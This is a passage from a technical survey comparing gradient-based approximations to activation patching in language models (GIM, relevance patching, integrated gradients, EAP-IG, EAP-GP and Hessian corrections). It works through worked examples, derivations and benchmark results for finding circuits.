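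Finally, GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input: queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two halves of a gated MLP. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with an input of 3, a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15. The product is 180, so setting the input to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient with respect to the input is 120, so the estimated change is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change.

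Halving is exact here because the replacement value is zero. Patching normally uses a value from a corrupted prompt, and if that value is 2, the product falls by 100. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 120, and the halved one gives 60. Edin and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that dividing by 2 is too coarse when a component affects the query far more than the key.

They measured each change's contribution on a related task, scoring input words. With Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, GIM scored 0.59 on a measure of how much the output changes when the top-ranked words are removed. Without the temperature change it scored 0.53, without the constant divisor 0.37, and without halving 0.09. The temperature change, which was designed for self-repair, therefore mattered least. The test replaced words with a blank, a large change of the kind that halving suits.

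Edin and colleagues evaluated circuits with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits of increasing size from a method's scores and measures the faithfulness of each. Faithfulness is averaged over circuit sizes, so a method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score 1. Values above 1 arise when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the behaviour and so produces a larger logit difference than the full model. Across eleven combinations of model and task, GIM averaged 2.13, edge attribution patching averaged 0.93, and the best variant with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, averaged 1.56. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance from a perfect match, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage comes from distinguishing supporting components from opposing ones.

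On Qwen-2.5, GIM scored 2.02 for indirect object identification and 2.47 for multiple-choice questions, while exact patching of individual edges scored 1.21 and 0.85. GIM would be unlikely to beat exact patching by so much if it only approximated the isolated effect of each edge. This suggests that joint effects are a better guide than isolated effects to which edges belong in a circuit, at least for this model. On GPT-2, exact patching scored slightly higher.

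This makes GIM's results harder to verify. A researcher who patches a high-scoring component alone may see no effect and discard it as a false positive, even though GIM ranked it highly because its effect appears only in combination with others. Edin and colleagues say that whether to measure joint or individual effects depends on the causal question, and that GIM naively assumes every perturbation reaches all the interacting scores.

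### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output by dividing it among the inputs. That method works backwards from the output and shares out each component's relevance among its inputs, using rules designed to keep the total constant from layer to layer. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the resulting coefficient $\rho_n$ by the usual activation difference:

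$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{corr}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \rho_n.$$

The method takes as much compute as attribution patching. Ordinary automatic differentiation computes the coefficients after the programmer marks parts of each layer as constants.

| Layer | Computation | Constant in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | centred input ÷ standard deviation | the standard deviation |
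| GELU or SiLU activation | input × a factor that depends on the input | the factor |
| Linear | weights × input | nothing, so the ordinary gradient applies |
| Attention | sum of attention weight × value | the attention weights |
| Multiplicative gate | product of two inputs | half of the product |

For activation functions, RelP replaces the slope in the backward pass with the ratio of output to input. SiLU, for example, has its lowest point near an input of −1.28, where the output is −0.28. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary backward pass gives the neuron's input a gradient of zero. RelP uses the ratio, 0.22. If the patch moves the input to 0, RelP predicts the rise of 0.28 exactly. If the patch moves it to 2, the output rises by 2.04 and RelP predicts 0.71, which is too low but closer than the gradient's prediction of zero.

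Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on the same 100 indirect-object prompt pairs as before. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
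| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The experiment did not use the attention rule, and the GPT-2 and Pythia models have no multiplicative gates, so the whole improvement in those five models came from the rules for layer normalisation and activation functions. The gains are generally smallest for attention outputs, where attribution patching was already mostly accurate. RelP still does poorly on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

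### Derivatives of a different model

Attribution patching becomes exact as patches get smaller, because the gradient is the model's true slope. The attention fix in AtP* keeps this property. GradDrop also uses true slopes, but of a modified model in which one layer doesn't respond to the patch.

GIM and RelP do not keep this property. In the multiplication example, a patch from 3 to 2.99 lowers the product by 1.198. The gradient predicts 1.200, while the halved gradient predicts 0.600 and would still predict only about half the true change if the patch were a thousand times smaller. No theorem guarantees that GIM and RelP scores approximate exact patching, so researchers have to compare the two for each kind of model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that researchers must also choose suitable rules for each architecture.

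*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes RelP's coefficients as gradients of a replacement model. The replacement model gives the same output as the original on the given prompt, but most of its nonlinear steps are linear. The paper's version of RelP holds attention weights constant, so a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. It would therefore miss the route by which head 8.6 affects the name-copying heads in indirect object identification. Edin and colleagues object to constant attention weights for this reason and keep the softmax in the backward pass.

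Halving has a clearer justification when the aim is to divide the output among the activations, with zero as the reference. Arora and colleagues prove that, in this case, each gated MLP on a path would double the path's score without halving, so five of them would multiply it by 32.

### Small circuits of neurons

Many researchers doubt that neurons are useful units for circuits, because a behaviour seems to involve so many of them. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas about 100 features from sparse autoencoders explained most of it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

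Arora and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the choice of what counts as a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP computes 14,336 activations, then uses a weight matrix to mix them into the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons scored these 4,096 outputs, each of which blends all the neurons in the layer, whereas the activation function acts on the 14,336 values before they are mixed.

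They compared the two choices on prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must be "have", not "has". They ranked neurons on 300 prompt pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. When they scored both with integrated gradients, circuits of activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of outputs. Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons then reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. RelP needed one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients.

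The ablations for these circuits covered only neurons and left the attention heads working normally, so the 200 neurons are enough for only the MLPs' part of the task. The circuits are far less sparse in connections than in neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They concede that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

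A second experiment tested whether high-scoring neurons have the roles they appear to have. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the answer from the capital to the state.

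RelP's advantage is smaller for larger components. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses whole heads and MLPs as components, Arora and colleagues measured how far circuits in Llama 3.1 8B were from matching the full model. The best version of RelP and plain edge attribution patching both averaged 0.08 over five tasks.

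## Averaging gradients along a path

Attribution patching gives inaccurate scores to saturated components because it uses the slope at only one end of the patch, whereas integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole patch. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, but the calculation works equally well for activations inside a model.

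Let $f(t)$ again be the metric $M$ when a component's activation is $a + t\delta$. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt = \delta^{\top} \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\,dt.$$

The left side is the isolated effect, and the right side is the attribution patching formula with the average gradient in place of the gradient at the clean activation. The equation is exact because it leaves out no terms of the Taylor series.

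If several activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ move together from their clean values $x$ to their corrupted values $x'$, each receives the score

$$\text{IG}_i = (x'_i - x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\big(x + t(x' - x)\big)\,dt,$$

and the scores add up to the total change in the metric, $M(x') - M(x)$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

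$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x'_i - x_i)\,\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \tfrac{k}{m}(x' - x)\big).$$

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass. With $m = 1$ the formula is ordinary attribution patching. When the saturated attention head's margin falls from 6 to −2, its attention weight falls by 0.878. Using a single gradient gives an estimate of 0.020 for this fall, while averaging over five points gives 0.78 and over ten gives 0.83.

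### Moving one component or all of them

An activation's score depends on which other activations change along the path. In the earlier example, $M(a,b) = 3a - a^2 + 2ab$, both activations are 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one.

If $a$ moves alone, $b$ stays at 0 and the slope for $a$ is $3 - 2t$, which averages 2. If $b$ moves alone, $a$ stays at 0 and the slope for $b$ is 0 throughout. These scores, 2 and 0, are the isolated effects. If both move together, the slope for $a$ is $3 - 2t + 2t = 3$ and the slope for $b$ is $2t$, which averages 1. These scores, 3 and 1, add up to the total change of 4.

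| Path | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each activation alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both together in a straight line | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| First $a$, then $b$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First $b$, then $a$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The straight joint path gives each activation half of the 2 that comes from the term $2ab$. If the activations move one after the other, the one that moves last gets the full 2. Attribution patching also gave $a$ a score of 3, but this was a coincidence. It left out the fall in the slope as $a$ rises and the equal increase as $b$ rises, and these two omissions cancel.

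Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles and values, but it doesn't always divide an interaction equally. If the metric is the smaller of two numbers that move from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the straight path gives the whole increase of 1 to the first number. Changing the numbers one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each number 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

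Moving one component alone therefore measures the effect of patching only that component, whereas the joint path measures how much each component contributes to the total change when all of them move from clean to corrupted together.

Using a separate path for each head also takes far more compute than using one joint path. With ten points, the joint path takes ten backward passes per prompt, however many heads the model has. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. They use separate paths on smaller models as a reference for judging Hessian corrections. Separate paths have little other use for whole heads, because a single forward pass gives a head's isolated effect exactly.

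### Edge scores with averaged gradients

Hanna and colleagues applied the joint path to circuits in edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, $e$ and $e'$, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients at the input of each component:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \nabla_v \mathcal{L}\big(e + \tfrac{k}{m}(e' - e)\big).$$

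The activation difference is the same as in plain edge attribution patching. Averaging also makes the KL divergence usable as a metric, because its gradient is generally nonzero on the blends.

Completeness holds for the embeddings, which move in a straight line at a constant rate, but it can fail deeper in the model. Suppose an input $x$ moves from 0 to 1, a component computes $u = x^2$, and the metric is $u^2$. The metric rises by 1. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $2u$, which averages 2/3 along the path, and $u$ changes by 1, so the component scores 2/3. An exact path integral would also weight the gradient at each point by how fast $u$ is changing there.

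In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared the faithfulness of circuits found with EAP-IG, plain edge scores and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The methods differed most on subject–verb agreement, where circuits from plain edge scores were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges. Plain scoring ranked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. Many selected heads therefore had no incoming edges in the circuit, so the procedure removed them, leaving the circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. EAP-IG avoided this problem by ranking that edge highly.

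EAP-IG was also ahead by at least 0.2 at every circuit size when the model had to name a country from its capital. EAP-IG led by about 0.1 in small circuits on Greater-Than, where the model must predict that a war that began in 1741 ended in a later year. On indirect object identification, however, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching soon passed 0.8.

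Better estimates of exact patching explain only part of the improvement. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects, always above 0.8, but its total error was not consistently lower. Across all edges, its ranking also matched the exact ranking less closely than plain edge scores did. It did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most to a circuit. The high total error is unsurprising, since gradients averaged along a joint path don't measure isolated effects.

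EAP-IG remains in use, although RelP has matched the faithfulness of integrated gradients with a single backward pass. The two methods don't find the same components. When Li and Subramani applied both to the same examples in five models, the rank correlation between the methods' component scores averaged 0.36.

### How many gradients are needed

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to the change in the metric, and adding points if they don't. In EAP-IG, this check works for the total score of all edges leaving the embeddings.

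EAP-IG needs far fewer points to produce good circuits. Hanna and colleagues tried 2 to 50 points on three tasks and found little difference in faithfulness beyond 2. They chose 5 to leave a margin. They suggest that finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral, and that matched prompts lie closer together than an image and the all-black image often used as its baseline.

They also tested a simpler alternative, averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG with five points beat this average on only one of the six tasks, subject–verb agreement. EAP-IG with two points did worse than it.

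The example function suggests why. Its slopes for $a$ and $b$ are 3 and 0 at the clean end and 3 and 2 at the corrupted end, so averaging the slopes at the two ends gives exactly 3 and 1. The EAP-IG formula includes the clean end but leaves out the corrupted one, so it gives $b$ a score of 0.5 with two points and 0.8 with five. Averaging the end slopes works less well when the slope peaks between the ends. For the saturated attention head, it predicts a fall of 0.43, about half the true value.

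Implementations can also place the points differently. With one point, the formula above is plain edge attribution patching, but Arora and colleagues note that the version in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark differs because it takes its single gradient at a different input.

### A path that avoids flat regions

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one edge on the indirect object identification task and found that its gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. They concluded that EAP-IG places too many of its points in saturated regions, and designed a path that depends on the model.

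The path starts at the clean activation. Let $G(s)$ be the model's output when the activation is $s$. At each step, the method measures the squared distance between the current output and the output for the corrupted activation $x'$, then moves the activation in the direction that reduces this distance fastest:

$$s_{j+1} = s_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{s_j} \lVert G(s_j) - G(x') \rVert^2.$$

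It then averages the metric's gradients at the points on this path and multiplies the average by the usual activation difference. Zhang and colleagues used five steps, as they did for EAP-IG. The table shows the faithfulness of the resulting circuits, in per cent, on indirect object identification (IOI) and on hypernymy, where the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". EAP is plain edge attribution patching.

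| Task | Model | Edges kept | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | about 800 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | about 5,600 | 62.4 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| IOI | GPT-2 XL | about 54,000 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| Hypernymy | GPT-2 small | about 800 | 45.6 | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| Hypernymy | GPT-2 medium | about 5,600 | 61.1 | 69.9 | 79.6 |
| Hypernymy | GPT-2 XL | about 54,000 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 93.6 |

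On indirect object identification, the advantage is large in GPT-2 small and almost gone in GPT-2 XL. However, the circuits keep a similar percentage of each model's edges, so they contain far more edges in the larger models. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the paper gives two inconsistent sets of results for the same circuit size. EAP-GP does better than EAP-IG in one (99.8 against 97.6) and worse in the other (99.0 against 99.5).

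EAP-GP took 233 seconds on indirect object identification, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for plain edge scores. The extra compute alone probably doesn't explain EAP-GP's better circuits, since Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG gained little from averaging gradients over more points.

The reasoning behind EAP-GP is less convincing than its results. The metric really doesn't change on flat stretches of the path, so they are not errors in themselves. Suppose a metric rises from 0 to 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Patching the activation from 2 to 0 lowers the metric by 1. The slope is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the change of −2 gives the correct −1. If every point fell on the steep half, the estimate would be −2. Skipping flat regions can therefore exaggerate an effect unless the formula also accounts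 for how far the activation moves at each step, and EAP-GP's formula doesn't.

Each step in the published formula also has length 1, however far away the corrupted activation is. The path therefore may not end at the corrupted activation, and adding steps makes it longer without making it finer. Faithfulness sometimes fell when Zhang and colleagues used more than five steps. They attribute this to unstable gradients near the corrupted activation, but the fixed step length could also explain it. No theorem relates EAP-GP's scores to the total change or to isolated effects, so it is best regarded as a ranking method that worked well in some tests.

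### Blending inputs or activations

EAP-IG blends only the input and computes all later activations from it. Marks and colleagues proposed blending activations instead, one group of parallel components at a time, such as all the heads in a layer. Earlier layers keep their clean values, so with enough points the scores for the group add up to the effect of patching the whole group. This method needs $m$ passes for every group, so its compute grows with the model's depth. Hanna and colleagues found that it produced circuits about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, so the input path, which needs fewer passes, is the better default for circuits of heads and MLPs. A third version, from the AutoCircuit library, blends every component's current output with its corrupted output in the same pass. Later components therefore receive inputs that are already partly corrupted, and their outputs are then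 blended again. This version did worse than EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

All these versions run the model in states that no real text produces. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that one argument for patching with values from a second prompt is that each component only takes values it would really have. That argument doesn't apply to a blend of the embeddings for "John" and "Mary". Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar concern about a rival method that mixes features from two inputs, suggesting that combinations unlike the training data could distort the scores.

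Completeness does not guard against this. Suppose we add the term $12a(1-a)b$ to the example function. The term is zero whenever $a$ is 0 or 1, so patching $a$, $b$ or both gives the same results as before. But it is nonzero between the endpoints of the joint path, and it changes the scores from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3. The scores still add up to 4, so the completeness check passes even though the ranking has reversed.

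## Correcting the estimate with the Hessian

Integrated gradients measures the slope at many points along a patch. An alternative is to stay at the starting point and measure how fast the slope is changing there. In the Taylor expansion of a patch's effect, attribution patching keeps $f'(0)$, and the largest term it usually omits is half of $f''(0)$. For an activation made of many numbers, that term is

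$$\tfrac{1}{2} f''(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}.$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one number changes as another number moves. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

In the example function $M(a,b) = 3a - a^2 + 2ab$, patching $a$ alone from 0 to 1 has an attribution score of 3 and a true effect of 2. The second derivative with respect to $a$ is −2, so the correction is −1 and the new estimate is 2, which matches the true effect. The second derivative with respect to $b$ is 0, so the score for $b$ stays at 0, which also matches its true effect.

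The correction removes the whole error here because the function has no terms above the second order. Real models have such terms, but the correction often has the right sign. The second derivative is negative for the embedding edges that attribution patching overestimated in tests by Syed and colleagues, so the correction would lower those estimates.

### Two backward passes instead of a matrix

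For the 768 numbers that a head in GPT-2 small outputs, the Hessian has 589,824 entries. The correction needs only the single number $\delta^{\top} H \delta$, which a computer can obtain without building the matrix. Barak Pearlmutter described the technique, the Hessian-vector product, in 1994. For one component it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and compute the metric.
2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient $g$, and keep a record of the calculation so that the software can differentiate it again.
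3. Compute $g \cdot \delta$, which is the attribution score.
4. Run a second backward pass from this number, treating $\delta$ as a constant. The result is the vector $H\delta$.
5. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ and halve it.

The fourth step works because $g \cdot \delta$ is a weighted sum of slopes, $\sum_i \delta_i\,\partial M/\partial a_i$. Its derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $\sum_i H_{ji}\,\delta_i$, which is entry $j$ of $H\delta$. In the example, the slope for $a$ is $3 - 2a + 2b$. Multiplying it by $\delta = 1$ and differentiating with respect to $a$ gives −2.

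### One component or all of them at once

These steps correct one score. A model with 1,024 heads needs 1,024 such calculations, because each head has its own patch. It is tempting to put the changes for all the heads into one long vector $\delta$ and run a single second backward pass. Component $i$ would then receive

$$(H\delta)_i = \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

which includes the changes in every other component. In the example,

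$$H\delta = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Half of this gives corrections of 0 and 1, so the scores become 3 and 1. The isolated effects are 2 and 0.

The joint product doesn't even require second derivatives. For activations that move together from $x$ to $x' = x + \delta$, the difference between the gradients of the two runs is

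$$\nabla M(x') - \nabla M(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta\,dt \approx H\delta.$$

The approximation is good when the Hessian changes little along the path. In the example, the gradient is (3, 0) on the clean prompt and (3, 2) on the corrupted one. The difference is (0, 2), which is exactly $H\delta$. Computing it takes only one more ordinary backward pass.

Adding half of this difference to the clean gradient gives the average of the clean and corrupted gradients, which Hanna and colleagues tested for finding circuits. Integrated gradients along the joint path also gives the scores of 3 and 1. The gradient difference is therefore a reasonable way to divide up the total change, but it doesn't correct an estimate of an isolated effect.

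In real models, the contribution from other components can be far larger than a component's own curvature. In their study of errors in attribution patching, Zhang and colleagues measured both for the heads of Qwen3-8B on indirect object identification. They combined each head's interaction terms by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the median head, the result was 5.8 times the head's own second derivative when they included 32 heads and 77 times when they included all 1,152.

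Random signs can separate each component's own curvature from its interactions with other components. The method gives each component's change a random plus or minus sign, computes one joint product, and multiplies each entry of the result by that component's sign. In the example, signs (+, +) give 0 and 2, and signs (+, −) give −4 and −2. Averaging these gives −2 and 0, the correct second derivatives, because the interaction terms cancel. But the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of products. At a ratio of 77, about 6,000 products would be needed to make the noise as small as the curvature, while 1,152 separate products would give every head's curvature exactly.

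### Large patches need several steps

A second-order estimate can be worse than a first-order one. Suppose a metric follows $1 - e^{-3t}$ as a patch goes from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, rising steeply and then levelling off. The true effect is 0.95, but the initial slope gives an estimate of 3. The second derivative at the start is −9, so the corrected estimate is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which has a larger error and the wrong sign.

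Zhang and Wang show that the error remaining after the correction is at most $L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where the constant $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. Halving the size of a patch therefore divides this bound by eight, but divides the main error in attribution patching only by four. The bound also grows faster than that error as patches get larger, and beyond some size the correction makes the estimate less accurate.

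Their solution is to split the patch into $K$ equal steps, with a new gradient and a new Hessian-vector product at the start of each:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{ms}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \nabla M(a_{k-1}) \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(a_{k-1})\,\delta \right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta.$$

The error in each step is proportional to $1/K^3$. There are $K$ steps, so the total error is at most

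$$\frac{L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6K^2}.$$

Five steps reduce the limit by a factor of 25. For the curve above, they give 0.88, close to the true 0.95.

The saturated attention head, whose attention weight falls by 0.88, also needs several steps. Five steps give an estimate of 0.92, but one Hessian correction raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.10 because the curvature at the start is small too.

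Integrated gradients can also achieve an error that shrinks as $1/K^2$, without second derivatives, if it takes the slope at the middle of each interval instead of at the start. The standard bound for this midpoint rule is $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(24K^2)$, a quarter of the bound for the multi-step correction, and each interval takes one backward pass instead of two. For the saturated head, five midpoints give 0.89.

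### The activation function and the layers after it

A much cheaper correction would use only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which has a known formula. If $z$ is the neuron's input and $u(z)$ its output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{du}\,u''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{du^2}\,u'(z)^2.$$

The first term comes from the activation function and the second from the curvature of everything after it. Zhang and Wang compared the full second derivative with $u''(z)$ in three model families. The full value was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using $\tfrac{1}{2}u''(z)\delta^2$ as the correction produced errors above 750%, far worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. They conclude that the response of the later layers is the main source of error.

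That conclusion is too strong for neurons. The local correction leaves out the factor $dM/du$, the neuron's influence on the metric. A neuron can have a sharply curved activation function but no influence on the behaviour, and then there is no error to correct. The curvature $u''(z)$ alone was therefore unlikely to predict the error.

Their own measurements also suggest that activation functions cause much of the error. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% when they scored neurons by their inputs, but 6.2% when they scored them by their outputs. Exact patching gives the same effect either way, so the difference comes from the activation function. The Hessian correction reduced the 35.4% error to 15.6%. Scoring neurons by their outputs, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, was therefore more accurate than correcting the scores based on inputs, and it takes no extra compute. An attention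 head's output doesn't pass through an activation function of its own, so the explanation based on later layers is more convincing for heads.

### Results for attention heads

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on the same 14 combinations of model and task they used to measure the error of attribution patching. Their metric was the log-probability of the correct next token, and they corrupted the Greater-Than prompts in the same way as the factual recall prompts. The table again shows the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. IOI stands for indirect object identification. Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time and uses ten points.

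| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
| IOI | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
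| Greater-Than | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | not run | 21.17 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Factual recall | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run | 71.35 |
| Factual recall | Pythia-410M | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |

On indirect object identification, five steps remove more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, the overshoot that the theory predicts for large patches. Splitting the patch brings the error only slightly below that of attribution patching.

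On factual recall, the correction helps little with the five most important heads, though it works well for most of the others. One step reduced the median error across all heads from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the error on the top five fell only from 41.57% to 35.79%. The reduction in median error is therefore a poor guide to how well the correction works on the heads that researchers are looking for.

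It is not clear why so much error remains. Integrated gradients along a separate path for each head should converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows. Yet in Pythia-410M on indirect object identification, the error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. The multi-step correction also stopped improving after about ten steps, though more steps should have kept reducing any error that came from the Taylor approximation. The metric may change too abruptly for a few dozen points to capture, or the estimates and the exact experiment may differ in some detail of the intervention. The small gains on factual recall are therefore poor evidence about how much curvature matters there.

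Zhang and Wang also tested Integrated Hessians, an earlier method that averages second derivatives along a path to measure interactions between inputs. It left an error of 10.15% in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. It removes only part of the error because it multiplies $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ by about one quarter instead of the one half in the Taylor correction.

GIM had a larger error than attribution patching in every row of the table except Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. It also found fewer of the top heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. This is consistent with GIM's purpose, which is to estimate joint effects rather than the effect of patching one head. However, in a separate test on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error across heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, and one Hessian step reduced it to 1.0%. Zhang and Wang describe changing only the softmax in their version of GIM,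 so these tests may not cover its other two modifications.

### Effects on rankings and circuits

A more accurate estimate is useful if it moves an important component high enough in the ranking for researchers to find it. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, attribution patching missed head 4.11, which it ranked 27th. One Hessian step moved the head to 12th and raised its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404. That was still well below the exact effect of 0.765, but the top 20 then contained the same 20 heads as the top 20 from exact patching. On Greater-Than in the same model, five steps raised the share of the top five heads found from 70.1% to 83.2%.

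The correction can also be accurate but barely change the ranking. Zhang and Wang applied it to sparse autoencoder features at two layers of GPT-2 small and reduced the average error by 81% to 86%. But the uncorrected scores already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with exact patching, so the ranking had little room to improve.

For circuits, they scored individual edges and used both measures from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The five-step correction beat plain edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on indirect object identification, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 for faithfulness and the five-step correction scored 2.15.

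These gains may not come entirely from better estimates of isolated effects. In Qwen-2.5, the five-step scores reached a faithfulness of 1.76 on indirect object identification and 1.33 on multiple-choice questions, higher than Edin and colleagues reported for exact patching of edges. As with GIM, accuracy on single edges can't explain scores above those of exact patching, unless the two evaluations were set up differently.

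### Flagging unreliable estimates

The same second derivative can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the correction relative to the attribution score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}.$$

Despite its name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable. For $a$ in the example, the score is 1/3, and the error is indeed one third of the estimate. In general, if $E$ is the error of attribution patching and $\hat{\Delta}$ its estimate, then

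$$(1-\alpha)\,\tilde{R} \;\le\; \frac{|E|}{|\hat{\Delta}|} \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\tilde{R}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{3\,|\delta^{\top} H \delta|},$$

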